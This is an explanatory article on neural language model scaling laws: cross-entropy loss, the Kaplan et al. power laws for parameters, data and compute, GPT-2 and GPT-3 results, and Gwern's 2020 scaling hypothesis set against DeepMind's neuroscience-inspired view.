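# Language Model Scaling Laws and the 2020 Scaling Hypothesis

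## Language models and how their prediction error is measured

Language model scaling laws are formulas that predict how well a text-predicting neural network will perform from its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the amount of computation used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) set out the best-known ones, which were developed at OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models. The scaling hypothesis is the bolder claim that enlarging such networks will by itself produce increasingly general intelligence. Some people drew this claim from the formulas and from OpenAI's GPT-3, released the same year. Both the laws and the hypothesis rest on one measurement, the average error a model makes in predicting text it has not seen.

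### Tokens, transformers and parameters

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". The next word is likely to be "blue", "green" or "clear", and unlikely to be "refrigerator" or "this". The model outputs the whole list of probabilities. To generate text, a program draws one entry from the list, appends it to the passage and runs the model again.

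The entries in the list are tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They chose pieces of words as a compromise, because a model with a fixed list of whole words cannot handle a string outside the list, and models that read text byte by byte did worse on large datasets. The method they used, byte-pair encoding, gives a frequent string its own token and spells out a rare one from smaller pieces. In the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used, a word averaged 1.4 tokens and a token averaged 4.3 characters.

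GPT-2 is a transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all later language models use. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, giving more weight to the tokens that matter more for the prediction. A small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The adjustable numbers that control these steps are the model's parameters, and their count, N, is the usual measure of its size. GPT-2 has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and about 1.5 billion parameters, and it can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time.

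### Pretraining, compute and fine-tuning

The parameters start out random. Training software feeds the model a passage, compares its predicted probabilities with the actual tokens, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over billions of tokens. This is called self-supervised learning because the next token in the text is the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. Researchers call this stage pretraining because it was originally preparation for fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples of one task, such as questions paired with correct answers. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, gives the example of fine-tuning the model on Amazon reviews so that it writes reviews for a given star rating and product category.

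Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × B × S

where B is the number of tokens the model processes between one adjustment of its parameters and the next, and S is the number of adjustments. The 6 comes from a simple count. Running a transformer forward on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to find the corrections takes about twice as many again. Their standard run made 250,000 adjustments, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 131 billion tokens in all. A model with 1.5 billion parameters on that schedule would need about 1.2 × 10^21 operations. Large totals like this are easier to read in petaflop/s-days (PF-days): one PF-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19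 operations. The run above comes to about 14.

### Cross-entropy loss and its units

To score a model, researchers take text from outside its training data and look up, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ)

Here T is the number of predictions, the sum runs over all of them, and p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) is the probability of the true next token given everything before it. This quantity is the cross-entropy loss, which training minimizes. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, one at 0.1 adds 2.30, and one at 0.01 adds 4.61, so the loss is high when the model is nearly certain of the wrong continuation. Because the logarithm turns multiplication of probabilities into addition, the total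 loss over a passage equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the whole passage.

The figures just given use the natural logarithm, so they are in nats. Base-2 logarithms give bits, and a nat is 1.44 bits. Perplexity is e raised to the loss in nats, or equivalently 2 raised to the loss in bits. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent, on average, to uncertainty among ten equally likely tokens. That corresponds to 2.30 nats or 3.32 bits per token, or about 0.77 bits per character at 4.3 characters per token.

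| Perplexity per token | Nats per token | Bits per token | Bits per character (at 4.3 characters per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,257 (equal odds for every token in GPT-2's vocabulary) | 10.82 | 15.62 | 3.63 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 4.32 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 2.32 | 0.54 |

A model's loss and perplexity depend on whether the average is taken over words, tokens or characters. Radford and colleagues report a perplexity of 17.48 per word for GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. That equals 2.86 nats per word. If the ratio of 1.4 tokens per word holds for Wikipedia too, it is about 2.0 nats per token, a perplexity of nearly 8. Equally good models can therefore have quite different reported perplexities. A model that splits text into longer tokens will also have a higher loss per token without being any worse, so bits per character is the safer basis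 for comparing models with different vocabularies.

### Why the loss cannot reach zero

A model would reach zero loss only if it gave probability 1 to every token that appears, which is impossible because the same text can continue in more than one way. Suppose that after some phrase half of all writers put "blue" and half put "clear". The best possible predictor gives each word a probability of 0.5, and its average loss at that position is 0.69 nats. A predictor that gives "blue" 0.9 and "clear" 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20 nats, of which 0.69 is unavoidable and 0.51 comes from its wrong probabilities.

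In general, prediction error has an unavoidable part and an avoidable part. The unavoidable part is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even when the true probabilities are known. The avoidable part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) calls these parts the irreducible and the reducible loss.

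Nobody knows the irreducible loss of natural language. Every measured loss is an upper bound on it, because a better model might achieve a lower one. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) therefore train a series of models on more and more data and treat each one's loss as a closer bound on the true entropy. Henighan and colleagues could estimate the irreducible loss for images and video but reported that even the largest language models of 2020 gave no meaningful estimate for text. The irreducible loss also depends on how much preceding text a predictor may use. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner (2025) found that the uncertainty about what comes next in many English texts keeps falling as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters, whereas Claude Shannon had suggested a plateau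 at around 100.

### Power laws and small exponents

A power law relates two quantities through a fixed exponent. For a loss L and some resource x, which may be parameters, tokens of data or compute, the form is

L = (c / x)^α

where c is a constant and α is the exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = α log c − α log x, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. That is why papers on scaling plot their results on log-log axes, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios: the step from 1 million parameters to 10 million is as wide as the step from 1 billion to 10 billion. If the points fall on a line, each multiplication of x by ten multiplies the loss by the same factor, however large x already is. On ordinary axes the same curve drops fast and then seems to go flat.

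What the exponent implies for cost is simple arithmetic:

| Exponent α | Loss after doubling x | Loss after tenfold x | Increase in x that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 71% | 32% | 4 times |
| 0.1 | 93% | 79% | about 1,000 times |
| 0.05 | 97% | 89% | about 1 million times |

Language models are at the bottom of this table. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.076 for model size, so doubling the parameters reduces the loss by about 5%. They themselves wrote of "diminishing returns". A straight line on log-log axes shows steady progress in one sense, but each equal step down requires many times more parameters than the step before.

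A few percent of loss can still be a lot. Because perplexity is an exponential of loss, it moves much further. Radford and colleagues trained four models of 117 million to 1,542 million parameters, and on WikiText-103 the perplexity per word fell from 37.5 for the smallest to 17.5 for the largest. It more than halved, yet in nats the loss fell only from 3.62 to 2.86, about a fifth, for thirteen times the parameters. (A power law drawn through those two endpoints has an exponent of about 0.09, though two points on one test set are thin support for any curve.)

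If the true law is a power law plus a constant floor, L = L∞ + (c / x)^α, the curve on log-log axes flattens as the loss nears L∞, and only the loss above the floor keeps falling in a straight line. If the floor for some text were 1.8 nats, an improvement from 2.3 to 2.2 would cut the total loss by 4% but the part that a model could remove by 20%. Small reductions in that part can matter: when Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned image-generating models to classify pictures, classification kept improving with model size after the generative loss had nearly levelled off. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their language data and fitted a pure power law. They noted that this law must fail at some scale, because it approaches zero as x grows and language has non-zero entropy.

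### GPT-2 and the state of the field in 2019

In 2019 many researchers expected that general AI, if it came at all, would not come from text prediction. Many pursued it through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. This method had produced DeepMind's Go player AlphaGo. Others looked to purpose-built architectures with separate components for memory or reasoning. In language processing, researchers normally collected a labelled dataset for one task and trained a system on it. Radford and colleagues described the resulting systems as "narrow experts", brittle when the data or the task changed slightly. Pretraining was already common and task-specific designs were beginning to look unnecessary, but a model still needed supervised training before it could do a task.

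To see whether fine-tuning was necessary, Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 standard tests without it, a setting called zero-shot. Most earlier language models had learned from a single kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or novels. For GPT-2, the researchers wanted more variety because they reasoned that a broad enough collection would contain examples of tasks being done, as when a writer quotes a French sentence and then translates it. A model has to learn some translation to predict such passages well. They collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least three "karma" points as a rough sign of quality. The resulting dataset, WebText, had about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text.

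GPT-2 achieved the best results to date on seven of eight language modelling datasets, in some cases beating models trained on that kind of text. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage that people can finish only if they have read at least 50 tokens of it, GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6. OpenAI estimated human perplexity at around 1 to 2.

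GPT-2's results on tasks were far more modest. It scored 55 at answering questions about a document, on a scale where people reach 89. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, 5.3 times the smallest model's share but far below the 30 to 50% achieved by systems that could look things up. Its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random. It scored 11.5 for French-to-English translation on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the best system trained without paired translations reached 33.5. Even this score surprised the researchers, because they had tried to remove foreign-language pages from WebText and found only about 10 megabytes of French in it, roughly 500 times less than such systems normally used. OpenAI's announcement also noted errors in the generated text, such as descriptions of fires burning under water.

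Scores on many of the tasks rose with model size across the paper's four models. Even the largest model underfitted WebText. Its error was about as high on the training text as on held-out text, a sign that it had not learned all it could from the data. OpenAI wrote that it expected performance on such tasks to "increase further with more compute and data", but it had not trained a larger model to check.

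## The scaling hypothesis and the steps of its argument

OpenAI trained the larger model within about a year. GPT-3, announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2, and it could learn many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer known as Gwern, discussed the model in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). He had expected the benefits of size to taper off by about 100 billion parameters. Because they had not, he now thought that the people whose faith in scale he had once considered numerology were right.

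### The strong and the weak form

The strong scaling hypothesis requires an architecture that handles every part of its input in much the same way and keeps improving as it grows. Gwern's examples are convolutions, the small repeated filters in image-recognition networks, and the attention layers of transformers. Once researchers have such an architecture, he writes, they can simply train larger and larger networks on varied data. More sophisticated behaviour will then emerge, because at some point it becomes the easiest way to do well on all the data at once. Nobody has to design a separate component for memory, language or planning. He compares larger networks to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain.

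The hypothesis covers more than text. Gwern calls GPT-3 a big part of general intelligence but not the whole of it. He imagines a successor that also trains on video, photographs and robot data, and serves as the core of a system that learns to plan by trial and error. He uses a separate name, the pretraining thesis, for the narrower idea that predicting text could be enough. Someone could therefore reject the pretraining thesis and still hold the strong scaling hypothesis.

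He ascribes the weak scaling hypothesis to DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory in London. On this view, a general intelligence needs many algorithms, roughly one for each function of a mammalian brain, and researchers must invent and tune them one at a time. Large computers matter mainly because they speed up this search. Each algorithm may scale well once it exists, so getting from the ability of a rat to that of a person could still be mostly a matter of making the system larger. Both camps therefore expect very large models, but they disagree about whether to train a larger model or look for a new idea when a model lacks some ability.

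"Weak scaling hypothesis" is Gwern's label, not DeepMind's. He tied the view chiefly to Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, and was unsure whether Shane Legg, another founder, shared it.

### DeepMind's own case

Hassabis had argued for approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) through brain science since DeepMind's first year. DeepMind's page for a podcast interview with him, *Demis Hassabis*, lists a 2010 talk called "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI". Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) made the case most fully in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that the number of possible designs for a general intelligence is vast and that probably very few of them work. The human brain is the only known example of a working design, so studying it narrows the search. It can also guide engineering effort. If an algorithm performs poorly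 in a machine but turns out to be central to how brains work, further engineering on it is probably worthwhile.

Their second argument directly contradicts the strong hypothesis. Brains, they write, have distinct, interacting subsystems for memory, language and the control of thought, rather than one uniform network that learns by a single global principle. DeepMind had already benefited from copying such an arrangement. Its DQN program, which learned to play Atari games from screen pixels, stores some of its past experience and learns from it again later, a technique called experience replay. *AI and Neuroscience* (Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick, 2017) describes the finding behind it, that when a rat rests after running through a maze, its brain repeats the pattern of activity from the run. In 2017, several abilities still lacked a good mechanism, including an intuitive grasp of physical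 objects, learning from a handful of examples, applying knowledge to unfamiliar situations, and planning with an internal model of the world.

This position is milder than the module-by-module copying that Gwern describes. Hassabis and colleagues call biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement", and they are interested in the brain's algorithms rather than its wiring. They also want planning systems to learn their models of the world from experience, without strong assumptions built in by an experimenter. Their examples of ideas with roots in neuroscience include convolutions and attention, the two scalable architectures that Gwern names. If they have that history right, the strong hypothesis already relies on discoveries of the kind that the weak one calls for, and the dispute is about whether any more are needed.

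The argument from the brain's modules is less secure. The brain shows that one modular design works, but a uniform network might work too, or might develop specialised parts during training. GPT-3 also weakened the list of missing abilities, because it could learn from a handful of examples without having been designed to, and that ability was on the list. Hassabis has continued to hold that important pieces are missing. After his 2024 Nobel Prize he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that getting AI to learn continuously "has not been cracked yet" (*Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*).

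### Moravec, Sutton and OpenAI

The oldest source of the strong view is an argument about hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked on computer vision in the early 1970s and found his computers far too slow for it. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought existing computers were fast enough. McCarthy believed the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, and jokingly put the number needed at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

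Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing speed needed to match the brain. The estimate started from the retina, nerve tissue whose work robot vision programs could already imitate. The retina detects about a million edges and movements in an image, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina took a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions per second. Based on the falling price of computing, Moravec expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. He attributed AI's slow progress to weak hardware. General computing power grew a hundred thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but the machines AI researchers could afford stayed at about a million instructions per second, so disappointing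 results from those decades were poor evidence against the methods.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is rough. By his own account, it went from 10^12 operations per second in 1974 to 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. It also covers only hardware. He thought that learning would replace hand-written code as machines got faster, but he was writing about robots and did not propose text prediction or any particular kind of network.

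In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, describes the same pattern in the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers first built human knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while and then stopped helping, and eventually a more general method that could use far more computation overtook it. Sutton argues that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper over periods slightly longer than a research project, so researchers who treat it as fixed will choose the wrong methods. He advises building in only general methods for finding structure, and names search and learning as two that seem to scale without limit.

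Many readers took Sutton's essay as support for larger language models, but he never mentions predicting the next word, and search plays no part in training GPT-3. He hopes for agents that can discover things as people do, and warns against agents that merely contain what people have discovered. A model that learns from a vast amount of human writing fits that hope rather awkwardly. His history covers cases in which general methods won but omits those that had plenty of computation and failed. In his notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen places Sutton at both the University of Alberta and DeepMind, so the essay did not come from a camp opposed to DeepMind.

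The idea guided research at OpenAI. Gwern quotes Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, as saying that the right ideas already existed and that the field had lacked data, compute and then "conviction" that combining them would work. Sutskever was talking about neural networks in general, and he meant labelled data. In the summer of 2019 he put it more simply: "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." He gave no formula or threshold. Gwern also lists Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, among the believers, but quotes no statement by him. Amodei's publications are better evidence of his views. He co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, the scaling laws paper by Kaplan and colleagues, and a 2018 OpenAI analysis of how fast the computation behind landmark AI systems was growing.

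### The argument in four premises

Gwern does not number his steps. The argument from larger text predictors to general competence needs at least these:

1. The loss on unseen text keeps falling, at a predictable rate, as parameters, data and compute grow.
2. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common phrases, it can lower its loss on varied text much further only by modelling what the text is about.
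3. That modelling shows up as abilities that people can use.
4. The scale at which those abilities become general is affordable.

Researchers have measured only premise 1, that loss keeps falling, and only over the range of model sizes they have trained. The evidence within that range is good. Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws to the loss, and GPT-3 roughly continued the trend. Extending the trend to larger models is an inference, though a more disciplined one than most AI forecasts. The power laws support only this premise, because a model's loss doesn't show how the model achieved it.

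Premise 2, that lower loss requires modelling the subject matter, is an inference about cause. Loss could also keep falling because a larger model learns more of the web's enormous supply of names, dates and stock phrases, without ever learning to reason. Gwern raises this possibility himself. He also considers that logical reasoning may leave so faint a trace in text that learning it would take more text than exists, or that current architectures might level off at poor performance whatever their size. Before GPT-3, he had found the pretraining thesis "logically impeccable" but unconvincing, too much like a magic trick. GPT-3's abilities changed his mind, so his main evidence for the premise is indirect. He infers from what the model can do that it must have modelled something.

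Researchers can test premise 3, that modelling becomes usable ability, one task at a time on a model that already exists. In 2020 they could predict the next model's loss to within a few percent, but they had no way to calculate its abilities. Gwern says he knows of nobody who predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did. In December 2020 he added that almost no researcher would say on record which abilities a model of one trillion or ten trillion parameters would have.

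Premise 4, affordability, depends on both the price of compute and the amount needed, and only the price was known. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, which Gwern puts at roughly $5 million. He thought models with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million, small sums compared with a particle collider or the $2 billion Manhattan Project. But nobody knew what loss would correspond to general competence, so nobody could say how much compute it would take, even if each increase in scale was affordable.

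The disagreement with DeepMind is over whether planning or lasting memory will come from better prediction. A believer in the weak hypothesis doubts this, but can accept that loss falls smoothly and that the money for scaling exists. The strong hypothesis is hard to refute because a defender can blame any missing ability on too little scale or too little variety in the data. Gwern demands that sceptics name the task and the number that would change their minds, which is fair, but the same demand applies to him.

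Gwern takes the idea of usable abilities furthest in an appendix written after 2020, where he claims that a pure text predictor can act as an agent. People wrote most of the training text, and much of it records them pursuing goals. A model that predicts such text well must imitate goal-directed behaviour, and a suitable prompt can elicit it. Gwern holds that a sufficiently accurate simulation of an agent is an agent. His example is SayCan, in which a language model planned the steps for a real robot to fetch a can of Coke. In a passage that Gwern quotes, a commentator called Janus objects that regarding GPT as an agent who cares only about playing roles is like regarding physics as an agent who cares only about obeying its own laws. Janus is distinguishing the predictor from the characters it produces, and Gwern does not fully answer the objection. The distinction may matter little in practice,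 though, since a robot that carries out a simulated character's plan has the same effects whether or not the predictor is itself an agent.

### Blessings of scale

Gwern supports the second premise by explaining why a large network should arrive at general solutions. He starts from a pattern he calls the blessings of scale. Although small problems are easier than large ones in most research, he observes that a deep learning network often becomes more stable, generalises better and learns faster when the model, the data and the problem all get bigger. For example, in CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels, agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to solve levels they had never seen. He also cites Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand, which trained in millions of randomly altered simulations.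 Its network learned to probe its surroundings at the start of each run and adjust to what it found, although nobody had programmed it to.

Gwern's best quotation comes from Matthew Botvinick, a co-author of the 2017 case for neuroscience, who spoke from inside DeepMind, the laboratory that supposedly held the weak view. Botvinick's group found that when reinforcement learning shapes a system's memory over a series of related tasks, the system learns how to learn, whatever its architecture. "You can't stop it," he said. The examples are uneven as evidence, however, because Gwern picked them to fit, and they range over games, robots and image generators that have little in common. CoinRun is the most useful of them because its contrast comes from the number of levels.

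He explains the pattern with a conjecture. A very large network, he suggests, contains a huge number of sub-models, each fitting the data in a different way. Many fit by accident, but their errors differ and tend to average out, which biases the network toward simple solutions. Sub-models that memorise examples or rely on superficial cues are the quickest to learn, so they dominate early in training. If the data is small or uniform, they also dominate at the end, because nothing in the data reveals their flaws. On large and varied data they fall behind, since they would have to grow without limit to keep up.

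In the case of addition, Gwern guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for adding would occupy. A table covering the 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers would therefore take less space than the procedure, but a table covering the 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers would take far more. Somewhere in between, the procedure becomes the simplest way to predict the text, and after enough examples the network may switch to it fairly abruptly. He extends the idea to learning itself, arguing that if the text contains a great many slightly different tasks, a general method for working out a task from its examples will eventually be simpler than a separate solution for each.

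Gwern's essay did not test any of this directly. He measured no sub-models, and his argument does not specify how much data the switch should take. The argument is also loose enough to allow several explanations for why GPT-2 had not made the switch, and he suggests that the model was too small, too shallow or too briefly trained. It does make a rough prediction that others could check, which is that more varied data should push a network from memorising towards general rules. The CoinRun result fits that prediction, but it was already known when he wrote.

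### Who acted on it in 2020

OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations and later created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment, a change that Gwern attributes to the cost of scaling. He thought the company had little to lose by betting on scaling, because it could not match DeepMind's staff and funding and so would never have won by DeepMind's methods.

Most other laboratories did not follow immediately. By 26 October 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern could find no model newer than GPT-3 that was larger than Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter model Microsoft had trained earlier. He excluded mixture-of-experts networks such as Google's GShard, which spread their parameters over many sub-networks, because he considered them a poor match for a single dense network of the same nominal size. He thought Google Brain was too attached to near-term products. He dismissed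 Facebook's AI laboratory and Tesla as uninterested and called the Chinese companies a question mark, though he noted that Baidu had published an early scaling study in 2017.

Gwern attributes the delay to the other laboratories' not believing in scaling. Money does not explain it, since GPT-3 used only about twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. But Gwern had only an outsider's impressions and the public record to go on. A laboratory could have been training a large model privately, or could have needed more than five months to build one. DeepMind's publications that year support his explanation to some extent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Its Neuroscientific Implications*, Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020) urged neuroscientists to look beyond image classifiers to deep reinforcement learning, but a review article for neuroscientists is weak evidence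 of how the company was spending its computing budget.

Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. But he asked whether people would soon be casually discussing systems 100 times the size that combined text, video and robot data with planning. An editor's note from October 2025 beside the question reads "Roughly, yes."

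## The 2020 power laws for parameters, data and compute

The first evidence that error falls steadily with scale came from experiments on data, long before GPT-2. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) describes an attempt at Microsoft Research to improve a grammar checker by giving existing algorithms more text before inventing new ones. The task was to pick the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Edited text nearly always contains the right word, so nobody had to label the data, as in language model pretraining. Banko and Brill trained four simple learning programs on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of words and was still rising at a billion. Most researchers at the time compared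 algorithms on a million words or less, where none of the four programs was near its limit.

Unlike Banko and Brill, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) fitted a formula, and did so for neural networks, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, the Baidu study that Gwern mentioned. They cut training sets into pieces, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the best network for each piece. Error fell as a power law of the amount of data in all four fields they tried. The exponents were about 0.07 to 0.09 for language models, 0.13 for translation, and 0.3 for both speech recognition and image classification. Most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. The study used roughly 50 years of GPU time. The researchers saw error stop falling on toy problems, but not on any real task.

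Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied the size of the model as well as the size of the dataset. Their formula is, in essence,

error ≈ a / n^α + b / m^β + c

where n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters, and c is the error that remains however large both become. (A further adjustment covers models and datasets so small that the model can only guess.) To test it, they fitted the formula to small runs, with at most a sixteenth of the full model's parameters and an eighth of the data, and predicted the larger ones. The predictions were off by 4.5% on average for ImageNet, a large image collection, and by 0.5% for WikiText-103. They kept the training settings the same at every size, so the results do not show what tuning each model separately would have achieved.

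Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that this paper made similar predictions, but wrote that it appeared after they had finished their own work. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), a later account of the Rosenfeld research, describes the OpenAI results as very similar and as corroborating that research at much larger scale.

### The experiments at OpenAI

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their dataset, WebText2, extended GPT-2's WebText with links that Reddit users had posted up to October 2018. It contained 20.3 million documents and about 23 billion tokens, and they set aside 660 million of the tokens for testing. For some experiments they cut the training data to as little as 22 million tokens. Most models read 1,024 tokens at a time.

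Their parameter count leaves out the embeddings, the tables that turn each token and its position into a vector. What remains is approximately

N ≈ 12 × (number of layers) × (vector length)²

For GPT-2, which has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, this formula gives 1.47 billion parameters. Embeddings add little to a model of that size, but they make up most of a small one. A model with two layers and vectors of 128 numbers has about 0.4 million parameters by this formula and more than 6 million in its embeddings. Models of different depths appeared to follow different trends when the researchers counted all parameters, but nearly all followed the same trend when they left out the embeddings.

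### Three laws

How much a model learns can be limited by its size, its training data or the compute used to train it. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate power law for each case, with enough of the other resources that they were not the limit.

**Parameters.** They trained models of different sizes on the full dataset until the loss had almost stopped falling, and fitted

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

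**Data.** They took one large model, with 36 layers and about 700 million parameters, and trained it on subsets of WebText2. They stopped each run when the loss on test text no longer improved. The fit was

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

where D is the number of tokens in the dataset.

**Compute.** Here data is plentiful and the model can be any size. For each amount of compute, the researchers asked which size gave the lowest loss, and fitted

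L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

with C in PF-days.

Each large constant is the amount of the resource at which the formula gives a loss of exactly 1 nat. The constants have no deep meaning, since they would change with a different vocabulary. The parameter law gives a loss of about 2.3 nats per token for a model of GPT-2's size.

The compute law had to be corrected for batch size, the number of tokens used for each update to the parameters. A larger batch gives a better estimate of the right update, but beyond a critical size the extra tokens help very little. Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical size depends on the loss, not on model size, and roughly doubles for every 13% fall in loss. Most of their runs used the same batch of 524,288 tokens, which was wastefully large for weak models, so they estimated how much compute each run would have needed with small batches and fitted the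 law to those estimates. Without this correction, the exponent was 0.057.

The arithmetic for the three laws is as follows:

| Resource | Exponent | Loss after doubling it | Loss after ten times as much | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 95% | 84% | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 94% | 80% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 97% | 89% | about 1 million times |

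The last figure comes from solving x^−0.05 = 1/2, which gives x = 2^20, or 1,048,576. The uncorrected exponent of 0.057 would give about 190,000. Since a difference of 0.007 in the exponent changes the compute needed to halve the loss by more than a factor of five, long extrapolations from these fits should be treated with caution.

Compute has the smallest exponent because additional compute is split between a larger model and more training tokens. Even so, ten times the compute noticeably lowers the loss, for example from 2.30 nats per token (a perplexity of 10) to 2.05 (a perplexity of 7.8). Halving the 2.30 loss would bring it to 1.15 nats per token, which may be below the irreducible loss of English.

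The power-law fits cover eight orders of magnitude in compute, six in parameters and a little over two in data. Kaplan and colleagues also tried other curves, including logarithms, and found that power laws fitted much better.

### Combining parameters and data

In practice both the model and the dataset are finite. A large model trained on too little text starts to overfit, which means that it learns peculiarities of its training text that do not help with new text. Kaplan and colleagues described the combined effect with one formula:

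L(N, D) = [ (N₀ / N)^(0.076/0.103) + D₀ / D ]^0.103

where N₀ is 6.4 × 10^13 parameters and D₀ is 1.8 × 10^13 tokens. The constants and the data exponent differ slightly from those above because the researchers fitted all the runs together. With unlimited data the second term vanishes, leaving the parameter law. With an unlimited model the first term vanishes, leaving the data law. Between those extremes, whichever term is larger determines most of the loss.

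These are the losses that the formula gives for two models, in nats per token:

| Training tokens | 100 million parameters | 1 billion parameters | Gain from the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 3.28 | 3.22 | 2% |
| 2.2 billion | 2.86 | 2.62 | 8% |
| 22 billion | 2.77 | 2.37 | 15% |
| Unlimited | 2.76 | 2.32 | 16% |

With 220 million training tokens, making a model ten times larger barely lowers its loss, but with 22 billion the loss falls by nearly as much as the parameter law predicts. How badly a model overfits depends on the ratio N^0.74 / D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model eight times as large therefore needs about five times the data to keep overfitting at the same level. By this estimate, the full WebText2 dataset was enough for models of up to about a billion parameters, and the largest models overfitted slightly.

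This rule concerns only overfitting, and is different from the rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed compute budget. It also conflicts with the finding by Hestness and colleagues that the best size of a language model grew more slowly than its dataset. Kaplan and colleagues noted the conflict but did not resolve it.

The formula rests on three principles. First, changing the vocabulary should only rescale the loss. Second, the formula should reduce to the parameter law when data is unlimited and to the data law when parameters are unlimited. Third, the effect of limited data should shrink in proportion to 1/D when the dataset size D is large, though the researchers were less sure of this principle. They justified the formula mainly by how well it fitted their results. It failed on the smallest dataset, where 22 million tokens made up only about 40 batches and overfitting began very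 early.

### Shape, architecture and kind of text

Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's loss depends far more on its size than on its shape. Varying the ratio of vector length to number of layers by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. For example, after adjusting for a small difference in size, a model with 6 layers and vectors of 4,288 numbers had a loss within 3% of that of GPT-2's 48-layer design. Only single-layer models and extreme shapes clearly departed from the trend.

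Because the exponent is only 0.076, closing a 3% gap in loss by adding parameters takes a model about one and a half times as large. The result shows that shape hardly affects the trend, which is the important point for forecasting, but an engineer with a fixed budget would still care about a 3% difference in loss.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a fixed amount of memory. LSTMs did as well as transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a good prediction can draw on hundreds of earlier tokens. Recurrent transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, did slightly better than standard transformers with the same number of parameters but slightly worse for the same compute.

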